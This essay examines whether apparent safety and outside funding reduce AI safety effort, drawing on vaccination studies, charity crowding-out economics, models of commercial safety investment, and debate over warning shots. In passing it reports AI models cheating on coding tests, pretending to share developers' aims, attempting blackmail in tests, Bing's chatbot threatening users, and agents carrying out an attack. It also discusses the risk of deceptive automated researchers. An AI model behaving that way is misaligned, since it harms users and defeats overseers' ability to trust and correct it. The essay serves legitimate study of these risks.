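The evidence comes mostly from outbreaks. In *Private Vaccination and Public Health*, Philipson (1996) used a national survey of American families from 1984 to 1990, which included the start of a large measles outbreak. He found that children got their first measles vaccination at a younger age in states with more measles cases. In a later review, he reports that the number of cases affected the timing of vaccination more than anything else he measured, including public health policies.

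*The Effect of Epidemic Measles on Immunization Rates* (Goldstein et al., 1996) examined the health records of children starting school in Chicago over eight years. The share who had received a measles vaccine on time was between 56% and 58% before the epidemic of 1989 and 1990, and rose to 70% during it. Vaccination against polio and diphtheria did not rise in the same way, so a general improvement in children's health care cannot explain the change.

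The response can be large even when the risk has not changed. Oster (2016), in *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?*, studied whooping cough vaccination among children starting kindergarten, comparing each county with itself over time and adjusting for nationwide changes from year to year. A large outbreak reduced the share of unvaccinated children the following year by 28%, or 1.2 percentage points. Yet an outbreak did not make another one in the same county more likely, so parents were not responding to an increase in future risk. The first few cases had the most effect per case, and the response was larger in counties that routinely told the media about outbreaks. Oster suggests that many parents treat the risk as zero until they hear of a case. In the published version, *Does disease cause vaccination?* (2018), she concludes that the facts best fit a model of people who are "both myopic and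 irrational".

More recent evidence suggests that outbreaks can lead people to seek protection, but don't do so reliably. AJMC (2025), a health-care publication, reports that the share of ten-month-olds vaccinated early rose from under 2% a month to 10% during the Texas measles outbreak of 2025. CIDRAP's *Texas measles outbreak may have spurred parents to vaccinate infants* reports that the rise began before federal health officials recommended early doses. But *Measles Vaccination Coverage After a Postelimination Outbreak* (Martoma, Martoma and Majumder, 2025) found almost no change after 90 children caught measles in central Ohio in 2022. The share of children who had received their first dose on time was 53.6% both when the outbreak began and twenty months later. This measure moves slowly because it includes children up to the age of fourteen, most of whom had passed the deadline for an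 on-time dose years before. Even so, a jump as big as Chicago's among the newly eligible children would have raised it by roughly one and a half points.

These studies also measure how demand rises when disease appears, whereas the argument about easy-looking worlds depends on demand falling when danger isn't visible. It is reasonable to infer that demand would fall, but few of the estimates test this directly. American vaccination rates did decline in the years before Oster's study, when most childhood diseases were rare, though she attributes that mainly to parents' fears about vaccines.

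### Where the comparison breaks down

Few reported AI failures could mean that systems are safe or that nobody can detect their failures, and the underlying danger may be growing as systems become more capable. Measles, by contrast, causes visible symptoms, so a low case count generally means there is little measles about. A parent who skips a vaccination in a year with few cases is often right that the child faces little immediate risk.

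Vaccination rates can also recover quickly, because the vaccine already exists and a worried parent can get it within days. AI safety research, by contrast, may take years, so work that starts after the first serious failure may be too late to prevent the next one. If the first failure is a catastrophe, there will be no chance to correct the earlier lack of work.

In another respect, AI safety is better placed than vaccination. Parents deciding whether to vaccinate mostly think about their own children, but some foundations and researchers choose AI safety because the danger is not yet obvious to others. Their effort should fall less in quiet periods than parents' demand for vaccines does. Whether it could make up for complacency among companies and governments depends on how much of the total effort they supply.

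The evidence is also mixed on whether alarm about one danger leads people to guard against others. Oster and the Chicago researchers found that outbreaks raised vaccination only against the disease that broke out. *The Effects of Perceived Disease Risk and Access Costs on Infant Immunization* found that whooping cough outbreaks also made parents more likely to vaccinate babies against other diseases. If responses to AI dangers follow the narrower pattern, a run of hacking incidents would increase work on security but not on problems that produce no incidents.

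### Whether easy worlds need more work

One objection is that a world that looks easy probably is easy, and so needs little work. With the first set of numbers in the Bayesian example, 85% of quiet worlds are easy. *Success without dignity* says it is plausible that aligning AI systems of roughly human ability will be easy or even trivial and that companies could do it cheaply, but also plausible that the problem is "fiendishly hard".

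But even an easy problem takes some work. On the curve used above, a problem with a difficulty of 10 has only a 20% chance of being solved with 5 units of effort, and a 1% chance with 1 unit. At 5 units, one more unit is worth 0.064, which is four times as much as at 20 units and more than in any row of the table. The objection therefore holds only if effort stays well above what the problem needs. Effort might stay that high, since companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe and reliable, but then the objection depends on what those companies do rather than on the problem being easy.

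People also have to find out that the problem is easy. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, predicted that the main research plan of the time would work in many worlds but not all. It also predicted that developers would be unsure whether their methods would hold for systems much smarter than people, and so would have to either gamble on deploying such systems or hold them back. Evidence that settles this question is useful even if it shows that the methods do hold.

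### Have researchers cut back?

Some researchers have become more optimistic. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, a post he presents as an invitation to debate, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that the work of making AI systems do what their users intend is largely succeeding. He compares current models to the world's smartest twelve-year-old, very nice and somewhat naive. In the forum version of the post, he asks why models would suddenly start thinking about taking over if they never have before. The strength of this argument depends on h, the chance that a hard world would have looked just as peaceful.

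Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports a similar change of mood among other researchers, though the publication itself is unconvinced, as the title shows. Many in the field once expected to have only one chance to align a powerful system, but progress has been gradual enough that developers can make mistakes and correct them. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky still fears there won't be time for that.

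However, optimists do not necessarily put less effort into safety. Leike, for example, is optimistic and runs a large alignment team. No clear public statement from 2025 or 2026 shows a researcher or funder cutting back or redirecting safety work because alignment looked tractable. People may do so without announcing it, but for now this half of the claim is mostly theoretical. Apparent ease could even attract some researchers, who prefer problems on which they expect to make progress and might join a field that looked hopeless a few years earlier.

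## Work that would have been done anyway

If a foundation pays for safety research and an AI company cancels its own version of that research, the crowding coefficient, c, is −1. Economists have studied this kind of displacement since at least the 1970s, mostly in charitable giving. They have found that how much people cut back depends on why they give and what they know about other givers.

### Why one gift can cancel another

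Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, showed that when private individuals pay for a public good, redistributing income among them does not change how much of it they provide, even if their tastes differ.

For example, two neighbours with $150 each pay for a shared garden. Each wants to keep as much for private spending as the garden receives in total. They give $50 each, so the garden gets $100 and each neighbour keeps $100. If $20 then moves from the first neighbour to the second, the first gives $30 and the second gives $70. Their new gifts undo the transfer, because the garden still gets $100 and each neighbour still keeps $100.

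They can't do this if one of them has no gift left to withdraw. A transfer of $80 leaves the first neighbour with $70, which is less than the garden already gets, so that neighbour gives nothing. The second, who now has $230, gives $115. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) proved the general result that small redistributions among contributors leave the total unchanged, while larger ones change who contributes and therefore the total.

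AI safety more often involves a newcomer who brings new money. If an outsider gives the garden $30, each of the two neighbours cuts back from $50 to $40, and the garden receives $110. Their cuts offset $20 of the $30, so c is about −0.67. They don't offset all of it because the gift makes them better off, and they spend part of that gain on the garden. With nine such neighbours, the same $30 would add only $3, and c would be −0.9. Displacement gets closer to complete as more people give purely for the result.

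All of this assumes that the neighbours don't care whose money pays for the garden. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* explains that such donors would cut their own gifts to a charity by the amount of tax-funded support it received. Real donors have other motives. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) lists social pressure, guilt, sympathy and the "warm glow" of giving. Someone who enjoys giving does not get the same satisfaction from another person's gift, so Andreoni concluded that crowding out would be incomplete. His theory also implies that moving money from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones increases total giving.

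People who supply AI safety work have similar motives. A researcher may want to publish their own result, and a foundation is unlikely to close its grants programme because another foundation has opened one. Both would cut back less than the neighbours do.

People may also not know how much others would give. Barbieri and Malueg studied contributors who don't know each other's costs or tastes, and found that displacement could be less than, exactly, or more than one-for-one.

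### Measured displacement of donations

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, ran a laboratory test with 108 economics students. In groups of three, each student chose how many of seven tokens to put into a common fund. Under the payoffs, self-interested players would settle on three tokens each. Other groups faced the same payoffs but had to contribute at least two tokens each, which imitated a tax. Complete displacement would have meant two fewer voluntary tokens per student and no change in the total. The taxed students voluntarily gave about 1.43 fewer tokens each, so reduced giving offset 71.5% of the tax. In the last round that each group played together, it offset 84%.

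The laboratory figure was far higher than earlier estimates from data on real donations, which Andreoni cites as about 5%, 13% and 28%. It may even be slightly too low, because a taxed student who wanted to contribute less than two tokens could not.

*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* later tested Warr's result by unexpectedly moving income between members of a group. As Warr had predicted, the group's total contribution did not change, although individuals adjusted their contributions by less than the theory implies. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie found that displacement shrinks as others give more, so an estimate made where others give little may be too high for a well-funded cause. They also found that warm glow explained little of the giving in their experiment.

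The widest comparison is *Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017), which reviewed existing estimates of how donations change with government support. About two-thirds of the estimates were negative, which indicates displacement, and a third were positive. The results differed greatly by method. An extra dollar of government support was associated with an average fall of $0.64 in donations in experiments, but an average rise of $0.06 in data from outside the laboratory.

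As crowding coefficients, these are −0.64 and +0.06, but the second is a poor measure of cause and effect. A famine or a recession can lead both governments and donors to give more, which would hide any displacement. Donors also can't react to grants they don't know about, and Horne, Johnson and Van Slyke found in 2005 that most donors don't know how much governments give. In the laboratory, participants know exactly how much the others must contribute and have few distractions. So the experiments probably show how far informed people cut back, and the field data that many people in everyday life don't respond at all. A more recent review, IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, also concludes that there is little evidence of displacement.

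AI developers are more like the laboratory participants than like ordinary donors, because their researchers read outside work on the subjects they study and can quickly change their plans. But a company's motives differ from a student's or a donor's, and none of these estimates measures how a company reacts to work that outsiders do for free.

### A developer with a target

Suppose a developer wants 100 units of one kind of safety work, such as testing to help keep a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice. The developer will use any outside work available and do the rest itself.

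| Outside work | Developer's own work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 130 | 0 | 130 |

The first 100 units from outside add nothing to the total, because the developer cuts one unit of its own work for each unit it receives (c is −1). After that, the developer has nothing left to cut, so c is zero and every further unit adds to the total in full. Outsiders who supply only 30 units therefore save the developer money without making its product any safer.

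An argument from September 2026 explains where such a target might come from. Because safety work has commercial benefits, a developer keeps funding it until the last dollar spent on it brings in as much as the last dollar spent on making its models more capable. If B(S) is the commercial benefit of a total amount S of safety work, and r is the return on capabilities spending, the developer stops when

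B′(S) = r

B does not depend on who did the work. If outsiders do some of it, the developer reaches the same S while spending less. Likewise, a safety researcher inside the company who does commercially useful work takes the place of somebody the company would otherwise have hired.

Displacement is slightly less than complete if the developer has a fixed budget and each additional dollar of capabilities spending also earns less than the one before. Suppose a company spends a tenth of its budget on safety, and the return on another dollar of either kind of spending is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. An outsider who does a dollar's worth of the company's safety work has in effect given it a dollar, which it splits like the rest of its budget. Ten cents go to safety and ninety to capabilities, so c is −0.9. The ninety cents may do harm if they speed up a race. The September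 argument also includes this harm but treats it as minor because developers' safety budgets are small.

The argument has several exceptions. Someone who cares about preventing catastrophe may do the job better than a replacement would, particularly where a superficial fix would pass the company's tests but leave a model that deceives people. Some companies may spend more on safety than their commercial interests require. The argument also doesn't apply to work that helps prevent extinction but does little for a company's profits, which the author says includes ambitious approaches to alignment and research on verifying international treaties. Advocacy for regulation is another exception because it can change how much safety work is profitable for companies.

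The author doubts that this kind of displacement has badly misled funders, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to do work relevant to catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face gave them a stronger reason. Funding work that a company might do itself within a few months has therefore become a worse use of a donor's money than it was a year earlier.

The argument holds for a company that knows the returns on its work and acts on them, but it comes with no examples of a developer cancelling a project because outsiders had already done it. A company that doesn't trust outside work, or can't easily fit it into its own systems, will repeat it, so the outside work won't replace any of the company's own. Outside work can also make a company's own work more productive. For example, a good public test for deception could give a developer something to train against and lead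 it to spend more.

### Tsoy's model of safety data

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds a fuller model in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies that use it for a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents less likely by collecting data for safety training.

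Let k be the number of data points a firm collects and n the number the provider supplies. The firm's total in effective data points is

N = k + n^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's data are less relevant to the firm's particular task. Accidents add b/N^β to the cost of each unit the firm produces, so more data reduce the cost, but by less and less. A positive β governs how quickly it falls.

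Now hold the firm's output fixed, as Tsoy's approximation does. Let A be the amount of profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises by one, and let λ be the price of a data point. The firm chooses k to minimise

A × b/N^β + λk

One more data point saves the firm βAb/N^(β+1) in accident costs, and costs λ. The firm stops collecting when these are equal, which happens at

N = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The right-hand side does not depend on the provider's n, so the firm tops up its data to the same total whatever the provider supplies. Each effective data point from the provider therefore replaces one of the firm's, until the firm collects none.

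To match the earlier table, let the target be 100 and ρ be 0.5. If the provider supplies 900 data points, they count as 30 (the square root of 900), and the firm collects the remaining 70. If the provider supplies 10,000, they count as 100 and the firm stops collecting. Only data beyond those 10,000 points make the chatbot safer. By the same reasoning, a charity that gave the provider's customers a free data set would have the same effect as the provider.

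By the same formula, larger fines for accidents would raise the total by increasing b, and subsidies for data collection would raise it by reducing λ. With β equal to 1, the firm's target doubles if accidents become four times as expensive or data points cost a quarter as much. A legal minimum above 100 would also raise the total, though Tsoy warns that strict rules cut profits and might deter firms from adopting the model or drive the provider out of the market. Giving firms 30 points' worth of free data would not raise the total. This supports the exemption for advocacy, because rules and fines change the target, while free work only helps firms meet it.

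One-for-one displacement depends on output staying fixed. Safer models let the provider charge more. If it charges by the amount of text the model processes, firms may produce less and want less safety data, so displacement could be slightly more than one-for-one. Flat subscription fees would not have this effect.

Tsoy also finds that competition generally pushes firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the provider may invest too little. The provider's data help every firm, but the provider can recover only part of that benefit through fees. Outside money might therefore be more useful to the provider than to the firms, if it pays for data that the provider would not have collected.

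The model is theoretical and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. It covers errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice. These become predictably rarer as training data increase, and they cost the company money when they happen. A catastrophe would mostly harm people other than the company's owners, so a purely commercial company might do very little to prevent one. It would then be near the bottom row of the table, with almost nothing for outside work to displace.

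### Gradual progress and industrial research

In 2022, Shlegeris made a related argument about the future, in which the best approach to alignment research depends on *takeoff*, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. If takeoff is abrupt, the danger will never look much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people who worry about catastrophe will do most of the alignment research and should simply try to solve the technical problem. If takeoff is gradual, AI will be a huge industry before it becomes dangerous. Alignment failures will appear in ordinary products, and companies will employ many people to fix them. Those who worry about catastrophe should then work out what industry will leave undone and do that.

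One proposed alignment method is *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot mistakes more easily. Shlegeris had come to think that companies would try simple versions of debate and similar methods whether or not alignment researchers had proposed them. He saw the researchers' contribution as an understanding of how far such methods could go.

Much of this is the level effect, since one more safety researcher adds less value in an industry that already has thousands. But some of it is displacement, because companies would have done the same work later. If an outsider develops a simple version of debate in 2022 that a company would have developed in 2025, the benefit is having it three years earlier, plus whatever others build on it in that time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had also argued earlier that, because gradual takeoff would bring so much more safety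 work, people with any influence over the speed of takeoff should generally push for a gradual one.

One critic replied that the danger might not become more obvious even then, because training an AI system on human approval teaches it to hide its faults. Shlegeris answered that people would notice modest misalignment in systems they used every day, as they did when Facebook optimized its news feed for clicks in ways that annoyed them, and that small catastrophes would probably make the larger danger more obvious. The critic responded that companies fix only the problems people notice. Facebook had a reason to change the feed when users were annoyed, but echo chambers were harder to correct because each user liked what they saw. If the feed has harmful effects that nobody has connected with it, the critic argued, the company has no reason to remove them.

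Another reader doubted that industrial work would help much, even if there were plenty of it. An engineer might make a self-driving car behave by adding many patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs, but none of them would help align a more general system. If both critics are right, gradual takeoff brings a lot of work on visible, product-specific faults and much less on anything else. For a contributor who works on the visible faults, c would be close to −1, while one who works on hidden or general problems would displace very little.

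### When solving a problem brings deployment forward

According to the arguments so far, outside work on problems that companies care about is mostly wasted. Wei Dai goes further in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, arguing that some of it does harm. A *legible problem* is one that company leaders and policymakers can understand, so they are unlikely to deploy a system while it remains unsolved. An *illegible problem* is obscure to them, so they may deploy anyway. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so they deploy very powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to solve the illegible problems. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing extinction.

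This argument and the argument from commercial incentives can't both apply at full strength to the same piece of work. If a company would have solved a legible problem by the same date without help, an outsider who solves it doesn't bring deployment forward, except through whatever the company does with the money it saves. The outsider's work then has a value near zero. Work can be as harmful as Wei Dai fears only if the company would not have done it as soon.

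Whether it is harmful depends on whether leaders really would wait. Let w be the chance that they would hold a system back until a known problem is solved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying it with the problem unsolved would add 20 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that if the leaders would have waited, an early solution brings deployment forward by two years and adds 10 points, because illegible problems get less attention. The reduction in risk from solving the problem, in percentage points, is then

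20(1 − w) − 10w

Solving the problem reduces the risk if w, the chance that leaders would wait, is below two-thirds, and increases it if w is higher. For example, the risk falls by 11 points when w is 30% and rises by 7 points when w is 90%.

Several of Wei Dai's readers thought w was low. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push leaders into deploying a system even if they saw clear evidence that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. A third observed that certain incentives can make people remarkably prone to overlooking obvious problems.

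Wei Dai replied that the argument could be restated to cover only safety problems likely to hold up deployment. His examples for most AI companies include a model that says it wants to cause human extinction and one that helps terrorists build biological weapons. This answers the objection, but the argument then covers much less safety work. Companies also have the strongest commercial reasons to solve these problems, so they are especially likely to do so without outside help.

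The line between legible and illegible problems is also less sharp than the argument implies, as Wei Dai acknowledges in the essay. One reader noted that if a problem becomes legible gradually, trying to solve it is probably a good way to help others see it. Another called legibility a "two-place word", because a problem can be clear to AI safety researchers but obscure to voters. Work on a partly legible problem may therefore do good by revealing the problem and harm by hastening deployment, and the balance may shift during the project. Wei Dai concludes that an organisation that has made a problem legible should consider moving on to a different one.

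Work on legible problems can also be a step towards solving illegible ones. Wei Dai attributes a version of this reply to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Researchers may need to learn how to align current models, which is a fairly legible problem, before they can align models that surpass their overseers. Wei Dai would ask whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on. Another commenter worried instead that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and his main example was training models on human feedback.

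Another reply to Wei Dai is that a powerful system could cause a disaster before deployment, during testing or even training. If so, delaying deployment gives less protection than he assumes, and solving known problems early becomes more attractive. He thinks the most valuable work is making illegible problems legible, which helps by changing what other people do.

The objections narrow the original warning to contributors choosing a project. If leaders already won't release a system until a problem is solved, work on that problem probably does little good, and may do some harm if the problem is solved sooner than it otherwise would have been. The argument is no reason to avoid a problem that leaders know about and would ignore.

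### Safety work under other names

Counts of AI safety researchers usually include only people who describe their work as AI safety. In 2020, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argued that these counts leave out a lot of relevant work. Academics study how trained models work internally, how to keep them reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and how to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Many do so for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, but their results may still help.

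The essay estimates that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and gives a formula for the relevant share:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, and CS is the part of C that overlaps with short-term safety. S is the share directly about short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety.

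With made-up values of 90% for C, 10% for CS, 2% for S and 20% for SL, the formula gives a relevant share of 2.2%, or about 2,000 of 90,000 people. The essay discounts academic work by 80% because it doesn't aim at the long-term problem, which leaves the equivalent of 400 dedicated researchers. A review of the field's output in 2019 included only about 110. With these values, most of the effort would have come from people whom the usual counts leave out.

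The conclusion depends on how much academics' work is discounted. Shlegeris replied that alignment probably requires focused attention, and guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. With the same made-up figures of 2,000 academics and 110 dedicated researchers, his guess implies a discount of about 98%. He still gave the essay roughly a 30% chance of being right about the relative contributions. Another commenter thought the same point could be made about almost any field, and gave the example of animal welfare, which is still neglected even though many academics study animals and some of their work bears on it.

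The essay describes the AI safety field as tiny next to investment in capabilities, and it does not conclude that the field is well supplied. Its author admits that the estimates come from rough guesses. He is confident that academia makes a notable contribution, but he is not confident in any particular figure.

Since then, a good deal of academic work has come to be called AI safety. A 2026 count used a language model to classify, from their titles and abstracts, 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences. AI safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a connection with a specialist safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The category's boundaries are fuzzy and the count misses some connections, but growth this large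 is hard to explain by classification errors. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the specialist organisations. This is broadly what Shlegeris had expected to happen if progress was gradual, though he wrote about industry and many of these papers come from universities.

The new work is spread very unevenly across subjects. The same count found 657 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, and only nine on control, which aims to stop a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. The count excludes preprints and blog posts, so it understates the amount of work on control, but interpretability is still a much more crowded subject for a new contributor. This crowding is mainly a level effect. Academics choose topics for many reasons, and few are likely to abandon one because a charity has funded another researcher, so c is probably closer to zero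 here than it is for product testing at a company.

### If AI systems do the research

Safety research would become much cheaper if AI systems could do it reliably. Forethought suggests that money may one day buy large amounts of automated research, which raises the question of how this would change the value of human work done now.

Tsoy's formula gives a rough estimate for commercially useful work, if automated research can stand in for data points. With β equal to 1, a hundredfold fall in the cost of safety work raises a company's target tenfold, from 100 units to 1,000. Thirty units from an outsider would then be a small part of the total, and the company could produce them itself for a hundredth of the old cost. Each outside unit, up to the target, would still replace one the company would have produced, but the company would save very little. An outsider who expected this to happen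 soon would have little reason to spend years on such work, unless the company needed it before then.

Costs would probably fall more for some kinds of research than for others. AI systems can make rapid progress where a test shows whether an attempt has worked, because they can try thousands of variations and keep the best. Problems with clear tests also tend to be legible ones, which companies will pay to solve. Work on problems that nobody knows how to measure would remain expensive, because people would have to judge each result. Automation could therefore widen the gap between problems that attract a lot of work and problems that attract hardly any.

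Some people expect even the obscure problems to be left for later. In the discussion of Wei Dai's essay, one reader argued that most of the philosophical questions he worries about could be left until after AGI exists, provided the system is *corrigible*, meaning people can still correct it. Another thought much of this work would have to be left to aligned AI systems far more capable than people, so human effort on it now hardly matters. On either view, someone who works on those questions today is doing work that a much more productive future workforce would otherwise do.

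Both replies depend on the AI systems being trustworthy when they take over the work. Before then, people need ways to tell whether an automated researcher is deceiving its supervisors and to check its results on problems without clear tests, because nobody could rely on the researcher's own answers. Companies will want some of this work for their own products, since an unreliable research assistant wastes money, and their efforts may well displace outside work on that part. They have less commercial reason to guard against a system that does excellent work for years and misleads them only when the stakes are highest.

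## How visible failures raise effort, and what preventing them does

A company that sees no commercial reason to guard against a danger may find one after something goes wrong, and a government may also become more willing to act. A *warning shot* is a visible failure, short of catastrophe, that could change what developers, governments or the public do. Many people who worry about AI expect warning shots to bring in much of the effort that is missing today. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that governments tend to react to harm rather than anticipate it, so pauses, deployment restrictions and compulsory oversight may be open to discussion only after a concrete incident. Advocates would then be asking officials to respond to a failure that has already happened rather than to a scenario.

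If this is right, hard worlds partly correct themselves, because they produce more failures and so attract more effort. But then preventing a failure may also prevent the effort that would have followed it.

### From a failure to a budget

A failure raises effort only if five further steps happen. People have to notice it, blame AI for it, and change their beliefs because of it. They then need a response that is ready to use, and somebody has to spend money or change rules to put it into effect. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the failure leads to more effort about a third of the time. If each has a 50% chance, it does so about 3% of the time.

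In an August 2026 essay, advocates of an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI give eight criteria that a warning shot has to meet. They hope to dissuade people from waiting for a disaster to build support for a halt.

- Likely: the event is plausible on present understanding.
- Timely: it happens while there is still time to prevent something worse.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
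- Sudden: the harm comes quickly enough for people to experience it as a single moment, before they can get used to it.
- Unexpected: it goes well beyond what the audience had thought plausible.
- Attributed: people see AI as a cause, whether or not it was.
- Backlash: it turns people against further AI development instead of making them keener on it.
- Response available: well-placed advocates have a legitimate policy worked out.

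The essay applies the first seven to several kinds of disaster and leaves out the last, which depends more on the state of policy than on the disaster. Two of its cases fail at different points.

| Criterion | Pandemic caused with AI's help | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible with present systems | Plausible, though defenders also have AI |
| Timely | Doubtful if the pandemic is severe | Probably |
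| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if daily life is disrupted |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful after years of smaller attacks |
| Unexpected | Yes | Doubtful |
| Attributed | Probably not | Probably |
| Backlash | Probably not | Probably not |

People might never learn that AI had contributed to a pandemic. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute, and a pathogen designed with AI's help might look no different from a natural one. The AI company's records could reveal who had asked for help, but the company might not have kept them or might hide them. A careful attacker would also spread the work over several accounts and models, or avoid monitored services. Even if everyone blamed AI, governments would want more of it to fight the disease. A severe pandemic could also occupy governments for years while barely slowing AI companies, so the chance to respond to AI's role in it might pass.

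Attacks on infrastructure are easier to trace. When hackers breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, how quickly they changed their code was a clear sign of AI assistance. But people have read about cyberattacks for years, and a gradual increase might never produce a moment of alarm. In 2015, attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security field. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers rushed to buy petrol, and the White House got involved. The essay infers that disruption people can feel matters more than technical seriousness.

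Even a strong reaction to such an attack might lead to more AI development. After disclosing that hackers had used its Claude models in 2025, Anthropic argued that the abilities the hackers used also make the models crucial for defence. If a hostile government were behind an attack, the public would probably direct its anger at that government.

The backlash criterion reflects what the authors hope to achieve. A failure that led companies to double their safety teams without slowing down would not meet it, though it would add much safety effort. Both cases also involve people misusing AI. The authors leave AI systems that escape human control for later work, although those failures provide more evidence about alignment and may be easier to attribute. For instance, there was little doubt about AI's role in the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI's own agents carried it out.

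### The same event can alarm one person and reassure another

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* uses the reaction to argue that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same behavior can look like a threatening machine to one person and a minor, easily patched bug to another. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so it is likely to look amateurish or even endearing. Sydney had no means of carrying out its threats, and people turned them into songs and jokes. A promise to take a risk seriously once there is a warning shot therefore doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

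Two reasonable people can disagree about how strongly the same failure suggests that alignment is hard. For example, both might start with a 30% chance that alignment is hard and expect a failure of this kind in 90% of hard worlds. One thinks it would also happen in 80% of easy worlds, because early products always have bugs, so their estimate rises only to 33%. The other expects it in just 20% of easy worlds, so their estimate rises to 66%.

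A near miss can even make people feel safer. Some people cite the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War as proof of how close the world came to disaster, while others cite them as proof that the safeguards worked. The essay also describes *normalisation of deviance*, in which people tolerate a fault because it has not yet caused an accident, until it combines with other faults and does. Investigators then find many warning signs that nobody had taken seriously.

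*Will there be warning shots?*, a page in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists warning signs that had already met with "a collective shrug". AI models had cheated on coding problems, pretended to share their developers' aims, and attempted blackmail in laboratory tests. Each incident had some innocent explanation, such as a contrived test or a model playing a role. The page argues that escape attempts will be old news by the time a model makes a more competent one.

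The founder of an American group that campaigns for a pause in AI development calls the hope for warning shots a fantasy of gaining support without effort. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it concludes that this would minimise cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have lost interest or don't believe it, and some start debating whether such patients should be kept alive. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups now get their information from separate feeds, which makes it harder for the public to hear the same warning.

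The campaigner's own warning shot was ChatGPT. She already had detailed views on what it would mean for a machine to use language fluently, so when she saw one do it, she left her field to work on AI risk. Most ChatGPT users did not. She thinks a failure will persuade people roughly in proportion to how well others have prepared them to understand it. If so, failures and public education make each other more effective, and neither reliably raises effort alone.

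### Do governments learn from disasters?

People who doubt that a disaster would lead governments to restrict AI often cite COVID-19. Before the pandemic, experts had warned about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The pandemic then caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and a laboratory leak remained a possible cause. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that banning the riskiest experiments would have required little sacrifice, since few researchers do them. Yet in August 2025 such experiments were still largely unrestricted around the world, although the United States was moving to stop paying for them. Restricting AI would be much harder, because some of the world's richest companies want to build it.

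Similarly, President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but that money had been removed by the time the plan became the Inflation Reduction Act. One participant in a 2022 discussion thought supporters of preparedness had enough influence to get the funding onto the agenda but too little to protect it from competing demands. Others pointed to smaller sums, of about $0.5 billion and $2 billion, that were still under consideration. People had noticed the pandemic and a response was ready, but the last step, funding it, seems to have failed.

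One disaster is weak evidence about governments in general, though. Governments reacted forcefully to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also acted before a catastrophe when they repaired computers ahead of the year 2000, paid to secure former Soviet weapons, and began tracking asteroids. One person who had worked on British policy during the pandemic concluded that influencing governments was easy and neglected. Politicians may also take AI more seriously than other risks if they believe it threatens their own lives and power. Sceptics reply that none of these successes required anything as difficult as restraining AI.

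Three Mile Island is a closer parallel, because it involved a technology with an industry behind it. In March 1979 a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released little radiation. President Carter appointed a commission, and federal regulators tightened the rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. By the end of the year the industry had also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its own plants. The accident raised safety effort, and it helped that the cause was plainly nuclear and that a regulator with authority over all the country's plants already existed. No American agency has comparable authority over AI developers. The accident's effect on the growth of nuclear power is harder to judge, because utilities had almost stopped ordering new reactors before it happened.

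A strong reaction can also be aimed at the wrong target. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that politicians might similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban much more capable systems, if enough of them were ready beforehand. They might equally use it to justify building better AI for defence.

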